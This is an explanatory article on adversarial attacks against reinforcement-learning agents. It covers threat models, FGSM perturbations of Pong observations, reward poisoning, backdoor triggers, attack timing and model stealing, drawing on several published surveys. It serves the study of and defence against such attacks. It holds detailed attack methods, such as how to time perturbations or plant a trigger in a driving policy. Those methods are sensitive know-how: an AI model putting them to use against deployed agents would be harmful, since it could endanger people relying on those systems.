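# Attack goals in adversarial reinforcement learning: inducing bad policies and exploiting poor generalisation

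## Reinforcement learning, adversarial examples and threat models

Adversarial reinforcement learning is the part of machine-learning security that studies how an attacker can make a learning or trained agent behave badly, and how a designer can prevent it. It joins two older subjects. Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by letting it act in an environment and rewarding it according to the results. Engineers have used it to build Atari and Go players, robot controllers and parts of self-driving cars. Adversarial machine learning studies deliberate attacks on learned models, which for most of its history were classifiers that sort inputs into categories such as spam and legitimate mail. *Wild Patterns*, a survey by Biggio and Roli (2017), traces the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues showed that a few chosen changes to the text of a spam email could get it past a linear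 filter. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) applied a standard attack on image classifiers to agents that play Atari games.

### An agent that plays Pong

Pong is a video game with two paddles and a ball, in which a player who misses the ball loses a point. At each time step t the game is in a *state* sₜ, which includes the positions of the paddles and the position and velocity of the ball. The agent receives an *observation* oₜ rather than the state itself. For the agents of Huang and colleagues, the observation consists of the last four screen images, each shrunk to 84 by 84 brightness values between 0 and 1, for a total of 28,224 numbers. A single image would not show where the ball is heading. The agent then takes an *action* aₜ, such as moving the paddle up or down, and the environment returns a *reward* rₜ, for example +1 for a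 point won, −1 for a point lost and 0 otherwise.

The *policy*, written π, is the rule by which the agent chooses its action. A deterministic policy picks one action for each input, while a stochastic policy gives every action a probability, π(a|s). In deep reinforcement learning the rule is a neural network with weights θ. What the agent should maximise is the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

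Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes distant rewards count for less. With γ = 0.99, a point won fifty steps from now is worth about 0.61 of a point won immediately.

The standard formal description of such a task is a Markov decision process, the tuple

M = (S, A, P, R, μ, γ),

where S is the set of states, A the set of actions, P(s′|s, a) the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′, R(s, a) the reward, and μ the distribution of starting states. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state depends on the present state and action alone, whatever happened earlier. Training looks for the policy with the highest expected return,

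J(π) = E[Σₜ γᵗrₜ],

with the average running over all the games that π might produce. Pong played from screen images fits a slightly larger model, the partially observable version, which Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, adopt for their survey of attacks. It adds a set of possible observations and a probability for each observation given the true state. The addition matters for security, because it separates what is happening in the game from what reaches the agent, and an attacker can change the second without touching the first.

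The *Q-function*, Qπ(s, a), is the expected return from taking action a in state s and following π afterwards. If the ball is falling towards the bottom corner, "down" might have a Q-value of 0.6 and "up" a Q-value of −0.7. A deep Q-network (DQN) is a neural network that estimates these values, and its policy is to take the action with the highest estimate. Training moves each estimate towards a target, r + γ maxₐ′ Q(s′, a′), which is the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best action in the next state. Because every target contains another estimate, a false reward in one state also distorts the values of the states that lead to it.

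An agent is first trained and then deployed. Training changes the weights θ in response to experience, and researchers usually assume the weights stay fixed during deployment. An agent that keeps learning during deployment has the weaknesses of both stages. Training can be online or offline. In online learning, the agent gathers its own experience by acting, so its current policy affects which data it learns from next. In offline learning, it learns from a fixed collection of recorded experience without interacting with the environment. In *A Survey on Reinforcement Learning Security with Application to Autonomous Driving*, Demontis, Pintor and colleagues (2021) consider offline learning useful for cars because a half-trained policy never has to drive in real traffic. A DQN learns online, but it trains on random samples from a replay buffer, which stores recent transitions.

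### Adversarial examples and the fast gradient sign method

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced the name in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a neural network give it a chosen wrong label. They found one for every sample they tried, and the altered images were hard to tell from the originals. Random noise with a standard deviation of 1, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, made handwritten digits barely readable, but the network still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes of about 0.06 reduced accuracy to zero.

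That search was slow. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step, the fast gradient sign method (FGSM):

η = ε · sign(∇ₓJ(θ, x, y))

Here x is the image, y is its correct label and J(θ, x, y) is the loss that the network's training minimises, which is different from the expected return J(π). The gradient ∇ₓJ gives, for each pixel, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The sign function keeps only that direction, so each pixel moves up or down by ε, and the attacker submits x + η in place of x. The best-known demonstration, which OpenAI describes in an article on adversarial examples, used a photograph of a panda. After a change of ε = 0.007 per pixel, about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record, the network labelled it a gibbon with high confidence.

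A linear model shows why such small steps add up. Suppose a model moves the paddle up when the score w·x is positive and down when it is negative, with weights w = (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) and input x = (0.6, 0.4, 0.3, 0.6). The score is −0.05, so the paddle goes down. An attacker who wants it to go up adds ε to every input with a positive weight and subtracts ε from the others. With ε = 0.05, the score rises by 0.05 × 0.5 × 4 = 0.1 to +0.05, so the paddle goes up. In general, the score shifts by εmn, where n is the number of inputs and m is the average absolute value of the weights. For the 28,224 inputs of the Pong agent and weights of the same size, ε = 0.001 would shift the score by about 14. Random changes of ±0.001 would mostly cancel out and typically shift the score by less than 0.1.

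Goodfellow and colleagues used this arithmetic to explain adversarial examples in general, arguing that neural networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear models. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) casts some doubt on this explanation. It reports that an image and its FGSM counterpart usually lie in different linear regions of a network, and that the network is more non-linear in the adversarial direction than in a random one. FGSM works whether or not the explanation is right. At ε = 0.25 on handwritten digits, it produced an error rate of 89.4% in one strong network of its day. Adding FGSM examples to the training data, a defence called adversarial training, cut the error rate to 17.9%, whereas training on random noise of the same size left it between 86% and 91%. When the adversarially trained network still made mistakes, its average confidence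 in them was 81.4%.

To use FGSM on a policy, an attacker needs a substitute for the correct label, because nobody labels the right move for each frame of Pong. Huang and colleagues assumed that a well-trained policy already prefers the best action, and computed the gradient that pushes it away from that action. A DQN always takes the action with the largest Q-value, so a tiny change to the input nearly always leaves the output unchanged and the gradient is zero. They therefore converted the Q-values into probabilities only to compute the attack, without changing the agent. In one of their examples, the perturbation amounts to a fake ball drawn below the real one, and the paddle misses.

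### Threat models

A claim that an agent is "vulnerable" or "robust" means little without a threat model, which states the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability. *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack* (2017) assumes that the attacker pursues the goal rationally within the limits of their knowledge and capability, so finding the best attack becomes an optimisation problem. Biggio and Roli use the same three-part scheme for classifiers, and Demontis and colleagues apply it to reinforcement learning, where the goal may range from lowering the agent's return to causing a particular wrong action at a particular moment.

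In a *white-box* attack, the attacker knows everything about the victim, including its network weights, and can compute gradients directly. Few real attackers know this much, but designers test against white-box attacks because they approximate the worst case. How close the approximation is depends on the attack method used. In a *black-box* attack, the attacker cannot look inside the model. Biggio and Roli object to describing this as zero knowledge, because the attacker always needs some idea of what the model measures. For example, adding code that never runs to a piece of malware will achieve nothing against a detector that watches what programs do.

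The two literatures use "black-box" differently, which affects how one reads their results. Huang and colleagues call an attack black-box even when the attacker has the training environment, the learning algorithm and the network architecture, and lacks only the victim's random starting weights. Under the definitions of Demontis and colleagues, this is a *gray-box* attack because the attacker has partial knowledge, and a black-box attacker has no knowledge of the system.

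*Transfer* makes attacks possible without the victim's weights. An adversarial example made for one model often fools another model trained for the same task, so the attacker can build a surrogate, attack it with full knowledge, and send the result to the real target. Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, did this to a commercial image classifier when they could see only its output labels. They asked the remote classifier to label a handful of inputs and trained a surrogate on the answers. They then nudged each input in the direction that changed the surrogate's output fastest, sent the new inputs for labelling, and repeated the cycle, so that their queries concentrated on the boundaries between classes. The remote classifier got 84.24% of the resulting adversarial examples wrong. Defences that hide or flatten the victim's gradients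 do little against this approach, since the attacker never uses those gradients. The surrogate can also be a different type of model from the target. *Transferability in Machine Learning (2016)* found that neural networks and logistic regression could both stand in for every kind of model it studied except decision trees.

Adversarial examples transfer much better between some models than others, however. Szegedy and colleagues tested six small digit classifiers on examples made for one another and measured error rates from 2% to 87%, partly because some of the models took larger changes to fool. In its review of earlier work, *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) links transfer to how closely a perturbation aligns with a model's weights, and notes that perturbations are similar across related architectures.

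Huang and colleagues found that adversarial perturbations transfer between policies, even though two agents trained on the same game from different starting weights meet different situations and could develop quite different internal features. Perturbations computed on one agent harmed another trained with the same algorithm. They did somewhat less harm to agents trained with a different algorithm, but in most games the loss in performance was still large. Wu and colleagues describe a later result by Fan and colleagues in which attacks built for a DQN kept much of their effectiveness against agents trained by two other methods, while attacks built for one of those methods had to be applied more often after transfer.

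The third component, capability, covers what the attacker can change, when, and by how much. Changes to what the agent learns from are called *poisoning*, and changes at deployment are called test-time or evasion attacks. The perturbation budget limits the size of the changes. A limit of ε on every pixel allows many invisible changes, while a limit on their total also allows a few obvious ones. For the Pong agent, ε = 0.001 per pixel adds up to about 28, enough to turn 28 pixels from black to white. To make a policy robust, designers often treat the budget as a set Δ of permitted disturbances and look for the policy that does best against the worst of them, which Wu and colleagues write as max_π min_{δ∈Δ} J(π, δ).

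An attack can be unrealistic even when its perturbation budget ε is small. In many of the tests by Huang and colleagues, ε = 0.001 was enough to cut an agent's score by at least half. But one brightness step in an 8-bit image is about 0.004, so a change of that size is lost when the image is converted back to 8 bits. An attacker who could alter only the screen could not deliver it. The result assumes an attacker who can change the network's input after its conversion to real numbers, which is a much stronger capability than the small ε suggests.

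### Where an attacker can reach an agent

The US standards institute NIST (2025) classifies attacks on predictive systems by six attacker capabilities, including control of the training data, test data and source code, and the ability to send queries. The list does not include reward signals or rival players. An agent gives an attacker more points of access than a classifier does, and most of them correspond to a symbol in the decision process.

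| Point of contact | Symbol | What tampering could look like in Pong |
|---|---|---|
| Observations | oₜ | The image shows the ball lower than it really is |
| Actions | aₜ | The agent's "up" reaches the game as "down" |
| Rewards | rₜ | A lost point arrives as +1 during training |
| Transitions | P | The ball leaves the wall at a different angle |
| Stored data | recorded (s, a, r, s′) | False entries sit in the replay buffer or the offline dataset |
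| Other agents | part of P, from the victim's side | The opposing paddle makes legal but peculiar moves |

Wu and colleagues add the model, since an attacker may be able to edit its structure or weights. Demontis and colleagues add the training code, though they think attackers are less likely to have access to it. False rewards harm only an agent that is still learning, because a policy with frozen weights normally makes no use of rewards, but false observations can do damage during or after training.

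The points of attack also differ in how much access they require. Changing pixels inside the agent's input requires access to its software or sensors. Changing the scene in front of the camera requires only physical presence, and Demontis and colleagues describe printed stickers that left a grasping robot unable to do its task. An attacker who controls another agent needs even less access, because they only have to play the game. The victim then does badly even though its observations are accurate.

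### Misconduct and failures of generalisation

"Policy misconduct" means harmful or unwanted behaviour that an attacker causes in an agent, either by deceiving a sound policy or by corrupting the policy itself. The phrase is a description, not an established technical term, and it doesn't imply intent on the agent's part. Missing the ball in Pong is misconduct if someone has tampered with the agent's screen, but not if the agent was just trained too briefly.

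A *generalisation failure* can occur without an attacker, when a policy that does well in its training conditions does badly in others, for instance when a ball moves faster than it did in training. The usual measure is the generalisation gap, which is the agent's average return in training conditions minus its average return in unseen ones. Generalisation can also fail when an agent remains skilful in new conditions but pursues the wrong goal, which is called goal misgeneralisation.

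The way agents gather data when they learn online exposes them to such failures. A classifier learns from a fixed dataset, but the states an agent meets in training depend, as Huang and colleagues note, on the learning algorithm and even on the random starting weights. An agent that soon learns one way to win may see little of the rest of the game. An attacker can look for situations the agent has rarely seen and bring one about. A limit on ε does not prevent this, because every pixel the agent receives is correct.

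## How an attacker's goals change when the target is a policy and not a classifier

An attacker who wants to fool an image classifier has a goal that fits on one line. Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*, write it as

min ‖x − x′‖ subject to f(x′) ≠ f(x),

which means finding the input x′ closest to the original x for which the model f gives a different output. Once the output has changed, the attack has succeeded. With a policy, a changed output is only a changed action, and the attacker usually wants something that lies further on, such as a lost game or a car in the wrong lane.

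One can treat a classifier as a policy whose episodes last one step. It observes an image, picks a label as its action, and earns a reward of 1 if the label is correct and 0 otherwise. Its expected return is then its accuracy, so an attacker who raises the error rate lowers the return by the same amount. This equivalence no longer holds when episodes are longer and nobody can say which action was correct.

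### No correct label for each input

Every image in a classifier's training set has a true class, whereas an agent's rewards don't specify the right action. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin et al., 2017) lists this among the features of reinforcement learning that a direct extension of classifier attacks ignores. *Blackbox Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Agents Using Approximated Temporal Information* (Zhao, Shumailov et al., 2019) lists it first among the differences between the two settings.

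Huang and colleagues used the victim's top-ranked action as a substitute label, so their attack pushes the agent away from that action but not towards any particular alternative. Lin and colleagues push the agent towards its lowest-ranked action. Suppose a Pong agent assigns Q-values of 0.60 to "up", 0.58 to "stay" and −0.70 to "down". A perturbation that changes its action from "up" to "stay" satisfies f(x′) ≠ f(x) but lowers expected return by only 0.02, whereas one that changes it to "down" lowers expected return by 1.30.

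Both methods depend on how well the victim ranks its actions. The action that a poorly trained agent ranks last may be harmless, or even better than the one it ranks first. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Hussenot and colleagues perturbed the observations of a DQN playing Space Invaders so that it followed a policy of their choosing. Its score rose substantially, to nearly the average score of Rainbow, a stronger descendant of DQN. If the DQN's original choices were treated as correct labels, every changed action would count as an error.

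### Success measured in lost return

An attack on a classifier succeeds if the model outputs any wrong class. For an agent, Lin and colleagues measure success by how much the attack reduces the agent's reward. This is J(π), the policy's expected return without an attack, minus its expected return under attack.

In a hypothetical episode of 100 steps, the ball is far away at 95 of them and the choice of action makes no difference. Each of the other 5 steps decides a point, and the agent wins all five points when it is not attacked. If an attacker flips the agent's action at the 95 indifferent steps, the action error is 95%, but the agent still wins all five points. Flipping the 5 decisive actions causes an error of only 5%, and the agent loses all five points. If the opponent scores them instead, as in Pong, the return falls from +5 to −5. An attacker who flips the action at five random steps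 also causes an error of 5%, but hits only 0.25 decisive steps on average, and the agent loses no points in about 77% of episodes.

Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference between the effects on actions and on scores in Atari games and Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart. Their adversarial perturbations caused unwanted actions more often than random Gaussian noise did, but the noise could lower scores about as much. They report that it also lowered scores about as much as earlier attacks that relied on more knowledge of the victim, and argue that researchers should have used random noise as the baseline. By contrast, the digit classifiers of Szegedy and colleagues withstood noise far larger than the adversarial changes that fooled them. Noise probably works better against agents because, when applied throughout an episode, it disturbs some of the decisive steps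 without anyone having to find them.

Random noise works poorly when the attacker wants a particular behaviour. Wu and colleagues report that Yamabe and colleagues could make simulated robot arms and cars imitate a chosen behaviour without access to the victim's policy, and that random perturbations did not achieve comparable results. Random perturbations have a fair chance of lowering a score because many sequences of actions do so, but far fewer sequences lead to one chosen outcome.

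Changing an agent's input can set off a sequence of effects that an experimenter can measure separately. The agent chooses another action, the environment enters another state, the return falls, and someone suffers the harm that the reward was supposed to represent, such as a car crash. An experiment that measures only the earlier effects does not support claims about the later ones. Wu and colleagues cite evidence that minor state perturbations reduced the "accuracy" of well-trained agents by up to 40–60% in highly uncertain environments. Without knowing which decisions changed, a reader cannot tell how much return those agents lost.

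*Security of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Demontis, Gupta and colleagues, 2022), the later version of their survey, includes collision rate, time to collision and the number of traffic violations among the measures for driving. These reflect harm more closely than a count of changed steering commands. But most of the attacks on driving in the 86 studies the survey covers took place in simulators, and the evaluations largely left out sensor noise, delays and changes in the weather.

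### Actions that change later observations

An agent's wrong action changes what it observes next, whereas a classifier's wrong label doesn't change the next image in the batch. If an agent moves its paddle the wrong way, for example, it has to choose its next action with the paddle in the wrong place.

The harm from one bad action can therefore shrink or grow over later steps. Zhao and colleagues note that a single misprediction does not usually disrupt an agent seriously. In Pong, for instance, an agent often has time to move back. Wu and colleagues point out that an attack's effects may also take several steps to appear, which makes attacks harder to design and evaluate. An experimenter who measures harm only at the attacked step may miss most of it.

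Total reward also combines two weaknesses. *SoK* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2023), a survey of attacks on systems with several learning agents, discusses an attacker who replaces the agent's chosen action with a bad one. The replacement does some damage at once. It may also bring the environment to a state the agent does not know how to handle, and any further losses then come from poor generalisation, without more tampering. The survey proposes measuring *regret*, the gap between the action taken and the best action in hindsight. Regret at the attacked step indicates how much damage a forced bad action can do, while regret over the following steps indicates how badly the agent handles the states that follow. Researchers more often report rewards or win rates, which do not separate the two.

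The past also limits the attacker. An agent that decides from its last four images has already received three of them. Zhao and colleagues assume that the attacker cannot go back and change these, so the altered input is

Ŝₜ = (sₜ + δₜ, sₜ₋₁, …, sₜ₋ₙ),

with the perturbation δₜ applied only to the newest observation. For the Pong agent, this leaves only a quarter of the inputs open to attack, so the linear model's shift of about 14 at ε = 0.001 falls to about 3.5. However, the altered image remains among the last four for three more steps, so a single change can influence four decisions. Zhao and colleagues also devised an attack that uses delay deliberately, in which a perturbation of the current input changes an action a set number of steps later. A classifier that handles each input separately gives an attacker no such opportunity.

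### When to strike, and when one strike is not enough

At every step of an episode, the attacker can either strike or hold back. An episode of L steps therefore allows 2^L attack schedules, as Lin and colleagues observe. For 100 steps that is about 1.3 × 10³⁰. Even an attacker limited to exactly five strikes has 75,287,520 schedules to choose from. Lin and colleagues write the problem as

min over b, δ of E[R₁], subject to bₜ ∈ {0, 1} and Σₜ bₜ ≤ Γ.

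Here R₁ is the return from the first step onwards, and bₜ is 1 when the attacker applies the perturbation δₜ. The limit Γ is much smaller than L, because an attacker who tampers with every observation is easier to detect.

Choosing when to attack is hard partly because there are so many possible schedules, but also because in most games the value of one attack depends on the attacks before it. An attacker facing 100 separate images also has 2¹⁰⁰ subsets to choose from, but can rank the images one at a time, since mislabelling one has no effect on the rest. Ranking works in the 100-step example too, because each decisive step is independent of the others. Lin and colleagues used a rule of thumb instead of trying to solve the full problem, attacking only when the agent strongly prefers its best action to its worst. In five Atari games, this reduced the agents' reward as much as constant attack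 did, with about a quarter of the attacks.

A rule that scores each perturbation separately can miss damage that takes a planned sequence. Suppose the paddle must move up two places within three steps to meet the ball, and each perturbation can at most make it stand still for one step. Losing one step does no harm, because the agent still has two steps for two moves, but losing any two makes it miss the ball. At the start, moving and standing still have the same Q-value, since the agent can still return the ball after either one if it plays normally afterwards. An attacker who waits for a gap between the Q-values therefore never acts, even though two planned perturbations would win the point.

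You et al., whose work Wu et al. review, make a related criticism of existing attacks. These attacks assume that the attacked policy will still perform much like the original, which prevents them from getting close to the worst case.

One remedy is to treat the attack itself as a decision process. The victim's fixed policy becomes part of the attacker's environment, the perturbation is the attacker's action, and the attacker's reward is the negative of the victim's. Demontis and colleagues describe an attack by Russo and colleagues that trains an attacking agent this way. The attacker can pursue other goals, such as luring the victim to a particular state, by changing only the reward. However, training a second agent requires experience, and the attacker must have somewhere to gather it.

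### Training data that the agent generates

Poisoning also works differently when the target is a policy, because a false reward can change the data that an online agent collects afterwards, whereas a false entry in a classifier's fixed dataset leaves the other entries unchanged.

An agent chooses repeatedly between two doors. The right door always gives a reward of 1 and the left door 0.5. The agent tries each door once and from then on takes the one with the higher average. If an attacker makes the right door's first reward appear to be −1, the agent always goes left afterwards. It never collects the evidence that would correct the mistake, and over the next 100 choices it loses 50 points of reward. If the agent had instead learned offline from 100 recorded visits to each door, a single false −1 would lower the right door's average only from 1 to 0.98, and the agent would still choose correctly.

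Exploration, which means occasionally trying actions that look worse, can repair the damage. If the online agent picks a door at random 10% of the time, it will visit the right door about once in 20 choices. After four untampered rewards, the average there is 0.6, which is high enough for the agent to prefer that door again. Exploration does not help against every attacker, though. Demontis and colleagues describe experiments by Majadas and colleagues in which the attacker could flip the sign of the reward whenever the environment reached a chosen state. Agents that explored less were more resilient. This may be because an attacker who keeps tampering gets another opportunity each time exploration brings the agent back to that state.

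An attacker can sometimes corrupt the training data without falsifying anything. Standen and colleagues warn against letting an agent keep learning while it faces a hostile opponent, even to make it more robust. The opponent's behaviour influences which situations the agent meets and therefore what it learns, so a patient opponent could teach it a poor policy.

### Goals as security violations

Demontis and colleagues distinguish seven goals and group them by security violation. An *integrity* violation makes the agent do something unintended, an *availability* violation compromises its legitimate functioning, and a *privacy* violation reveals private information about the system or its training data. They write s^T for a target state, π^T for a target policy and π^B for a policy with a backdoor, which is a behaviour that appears only when a particular signal is present.

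| What the attacker acts on | Integrity | Availability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trained agent | Reach a target state, reach(s^T); minimise the return, min(R) | None listed | Steal the model, steal(M) |
| An agent in training | Learn a backdoor, learn(π^B); learn a target policy on some states only, learn(π^T_s) | Learn a target policy everywhere, learn(π^T); learn any policy other than the intended one, learn(π^U) | None listed |

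The survey uses driving examples to distinguish the training goals. A car that learns to drive on the left in a country that drives on the right has learned a target policy in all states. A car that drives well but always exits roundabouts incorrectly has learned a target policy in some states. A car with a backdoor might behave unpredictably only at a stop sign with a yellow sticker. Unlike a roundabout, which is an ordinary part of the road, the sticker is a signal that the attacker can supply at a chosen moment.

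The boundary between integrity and availability is debatable. In this scheme, a car that has learned to drive on the wrong side is an availability failure because it can no longer do its job, but if an attacker alters a car's camera images to drive it into a guardrail, that is an integrity failure, even though this car can't do its job either. The specific goals are more informative than the three headings because each has its own measure of success, such as lost return, arrival at s^T, or agreement with π^T.

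Research has concentrated on minimising the return, which is the goal of 27 of the 54 entries in the survey's catalogue of attacks. Nine aim to bring the agent to a target state, nine to teach it a target policy in every state, and two to teach it a target policy in only some states. Five plant a backdoor, one prevents the agent from learning the intended policy, and one steals the model.

Some attackers do not fit the scheme well because they want a benefit for themselves. Demontis and colleagues describe work by Qu and colleagues in which a group of vehicles try to shorten their own journeys by reporting false traffic conditions, including duplicates of themselves, to an agent that controls traffic signals. The catalogue lists the goal as reaching a target state, but the drivers do not care about any particular state, and the delay to everyone else is a side effect.

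### Stealing a policy

In *model stealing*, the attacker watches a trained agent act and builds a copy without the owner's consent. Demontis and colleagues found only one study of it, by Chen and colleagues, who assumed black-box access. They first identified the family of algorithms that had produced the victim, then trained a copy by imitation learning, in which a model learns to reproduce another agent's observed actions. A competitor who wants a good product needs *accuracy*, meaning a copy that performs at least as well as the original. *Fidelity*, meaning a copy that behaves like the original, including its mistakes, is more useful to someone planning an attack, because the attack will exploit those mistakes.

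A copy can agree with the victim on most actions and still play badly. In the 100-step game, a copy that matches the original at the 95 steps where the action doesn't matter, but differs at the 5 decisive ones, has 95% agreement and wins no points. Imperfect prediction can still be useful to an attacker. Zhao and colleagues built a model by watching agents play, without knowing how they were trained. It predicted a DQN's next ten actions with 97% accuracy in Pong, 83% in Cartpole and 82% in Space Invaders, and they used it to craft perturbations for the original agent. Theft doesn't change the victim's return, so an owner who monitors only performance may not notice it.

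### Sorting attacks by goal, component or vector

Other surveys sort the same literature by the component under attack. Wu and colleagues use headings for the state space, the action space, the reward function and the model, and Lei's *Survey of reinforcement learning security and privacy* uses a similar division into state, action, environment and reward. This helps an engineer decide which channel to protect, but it obscures the attacker's purpose. Under manipulated observations, Wu and colleagues discuss attacks that lower the return, attacks that impose a chosen behaviour, and MARNet, a method that plants triggers in teams of cooperating agents. Protecting the camera feed after deployment may stop the first two kinds of attack, but MARNet also corrupts actions and rewards.

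Sorting attacks by goal has the opposite weakness, because it groups attackers with very different access. "Minimise the return" covers both an attacker who computes gradients from the victim's weights and one who only controls an opposing player. Demontis and colleagues compensate by recording what each attacker changes and knows, which makes their catalogue more useful for choosing a defence than the table of goals alone.

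Standen and colleagues start from the *attack vector*, the means by which an attacker reaches the agent. They distinguish five: altering observations, altering actions, altering messages between agents, sending new malicious messages, and producing natural adversarial examples, which are real situations that an opponent brings about through its own legal actions. Altering a message is harder than sending a new one because the attacker must intercept it, but the altered message comes from a sender that the victim trusts. The scheme covers only attacks during execution, so it omits poisoning and most backdoors.

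Standen and colleagues classify an attack's objective separately from its method. They use "untargeted" for attacks that aim to alter the agent's behaviour without a specific goal, and list attacks on the reward as another category. By that definition, flipping the 95 indifferent actions in the 100-step game is a successful untargeted attack. Wu and colleagues use the term for attacks that aim to reduce the return, so by their definition the same attack fails completely. Papers that report a success rate for "untargeted attacks" therefore need to define the term.

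### What carries over from classifiers

Huang and colleagues showed experimentally that gradient methods and transfer between models carry over from attacks on classifiers to attacks on policies. Demontis and colleagues go further and describe attacks on reinforcement learning in general as adaptations of earlier attacks on classifiers.

| Attack | First work on classifiers | First work on agents |
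|---|---|---|
| Altered inputs after training | 2004–2005 | 2017 |
| Poisoning that stops the model from working properly | 2012 | 2017 |
| Poisoning aimed at particular inputs or states | 2017 | 2018 |
| Backdoors | 2017 | 2020 |
| Model stealing | 2016 | 2021 |

Some attacks on classifiers had not yet been applied to reinforcement learning when Demontis and colleagues wrote. They found no demonstrations of attacks that slow down a reinforcement learning model. Such attacks could be dangerous in a car that has to react in real time. They also called for work on membership inference, in which an attacker works out whether a particular record was in the training data.

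The claim that attacks on reinforcement learning descend from attacks on classifiers fits some attacks better than others. Standen and colleagues consider altered actions unique to reinforcement learning, since a classifier's output does not pass through a motor or a game engine that could carry out a different action. An opponent who wins through strange but legal moves also has no close counterpart among the classifier attacks in the chronology, where the attacker alters an input, corrupts the training or copies the model.

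How much carries over from attacks on classifiers also depends on the task. The setting closest to classification is the *contextual bandit*, in which the agent observes a situation, acts and receives a reward, but its action doesn't affect the next situation. Choosing which news article to show each new visitor is a rough example. There is still no label for the best article, and the agent still generates its own training data, but someone who attacks after training gains nothing from planning over several steps. Demontis and colleagues trace the first targeted poisoning attack in reinforcement learning to 2018 work on contextual bandits.

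According to Demontis and colleagues, every existing defence for deep reinforcement learning adopts a technique first developed for classification. These defences have transferred less successfully than the attacks. In adversarial training, for example, a classifier's designer can pair each altered image with its true label, but an agent has no such label and has to learn from the rewards it earns under attack. Standen and colleagues report that adversarial training makes agents robust only to the specific attack used in training. An attacker who changes the timing or the goal may bring the agent to states it never visited during that training.

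## Lowering the reward of a trained agent

An attacker who only wants a trained agent to do badly doesn't have to decide what it should do instead. The victim's policy π stays fixed, and the attacker picks a perturbation δₜ for each observation so as to minimise

E[Σₜ γᵗR(sₜ, aₜ)], with aₜ drawn from π(·|sₜ + δₜ) and ‖δₜ‖ ≤ ε.

The environment responds to the true state sₜ throughout. Since 2017, researchers have made attacks with this objective much stronger, mostly by accounting for effects beyond the victim's next action.

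### An attack at every step

The simplest method perturbs every observation in the episode and computes each perturbation independently. Huang and colleagues tested this with the fast gradient sign method in the Atari games Chopper Command, Pong, Seaquest and Space Invaders. They trained agents for each game with DQN and with two algorithms, TRPO and A3C, whose networks output action probabilities directly. For each pairing of game and algorithm, they trained five agents from different starting weights, kept up to three of the best, and averaged the score under attack over ten episodes. An ε of 0.001 often halved the score. All three algorithms produced vulnerable agents, but those trained with DQN tended to lose the most.

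Huang and colleagues also varied how the attacker distributes the perturbation budget. Changing a few pixels by a large amount did more damage than changing every pixel slightly. In most cases, these concentrated changes harmed an agent trained with a different algorithm nearly as much as the agent they were computed for. Perhaps this is because a fake ball made from a few altered pixels looks real to any agent that has learned to follow the ball, whereas a faint pattern over the whole image exploits the weights of a particular network.

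### Choosing the moment

To avoid wasting perturbations on steps where the choice hardly matters, Lin and colleagues, in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, score each state by how strongly the agent prefers its favourite action to its least favourite:

c(s) = maxₐ π(a|s) − minₐ π(a|s).

The attacker strikes when c(s) ≥ β and otherwise leaves the observation alone. Raising the threshold β makes attacks rarer. For a DQN, π comes from the softmax function, which makes each action's probability proportional to the exponential of its Q-value. The earlier Pong agent's Q-values of 0.60 for "up", 0.58 for "stay" and −0.70 for "down" give probabilities of 0.44, 0.44 and 0.12, so c is about 0.32. When the ball is far away, the Q-values might be 0.30, 0.29 and 0.28, so c is less than 0.01. With β = 0.2, the attacker strikes in the first state and waits in the second.

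Lin and colleagues tested their attacks on DQN and A3C agents, changing each pixel by at most 0.007. They matched the effect of the constant attack with a quarter as many perturbations. They found this rate, the lowest that worked, by trying different values of β, so an attacker who had to fix β in advance might need more. The A3C agents resisted the attacks better than the DQN agents in every game except Pong.

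The score c(s) does not account for what the attacker could do next, so it misses planned attacks such as the one on the paddle that must move twice.

### The strongest attack as a decision problem

In 2020 Huan Zhang and colleagues defined the *state-adversarial Markov decision process*, which adds an attacker to an ordinary Markov decision process. Each state s has a set B(s) of false observations that the attacker may show the agent, such as everything within ε of the true state. The attacker's rule ν picks one of them. The agent sees ν(s) and draws its action a from π(·|ν(s)), but the reward R(s, a) and the next state, drawn from P(·|s, a), still depend on the true state.

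For a fixed π, this gives exact terms to the idea of treating the attack as a decision process. In state s the attacker's action is to show a false observation ŝ from B(s). The attacker's expected reward is −Σₐ π(a|ŝ)R(s, a), and the next state is s′ with probability Σₐ π(a|ŝ)P(s′|s, a). These quantities depend only on s and ŝ, so this is an ordinary Markov decision process. Write W(s) for the victim's expected return from s under the strongest attack. It satisfies

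W(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) [R(s, a) + γ Σₛ′ P(s′|s, a) W(s′)].

W appears on both sides because the attacker will keep attacking from s′. A greedy attack ignores these later attacks. It either maximises the change in the victim's action probabilities or lowers the victim's own Q-value, which is calculated as if the attacks stop after the current step.

Suppose a robot walks past a ledge. One false observation would make it bump into a wall, losing 1 point but ending up past the ledge. Another would make it step to the edge, where it would lose nothing if left undisturbed, because it would step back and finish normally. But a second false observation at the edge would make it fall and lose 10 points. A greedy attacker that uses the robot's ordinary Q-values chooses the bump, because they show a loss of 1 for the bump and 0 for the step to the edge. The recursion gives W(edge) =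 −10, and therefore also −10 at the start, so the strongest attacker sends the robot to the edge.

### Learned attackers

Attackers can solve the recursion exactly for small problems, but when the agent has thousands of inputs, they train a second agent to approximate the solution. The simplest version, SA-RL, trains a network that outputs the perturbation directly. This is hard against image-based agents because the attacking network has to choose a value for every pixel.

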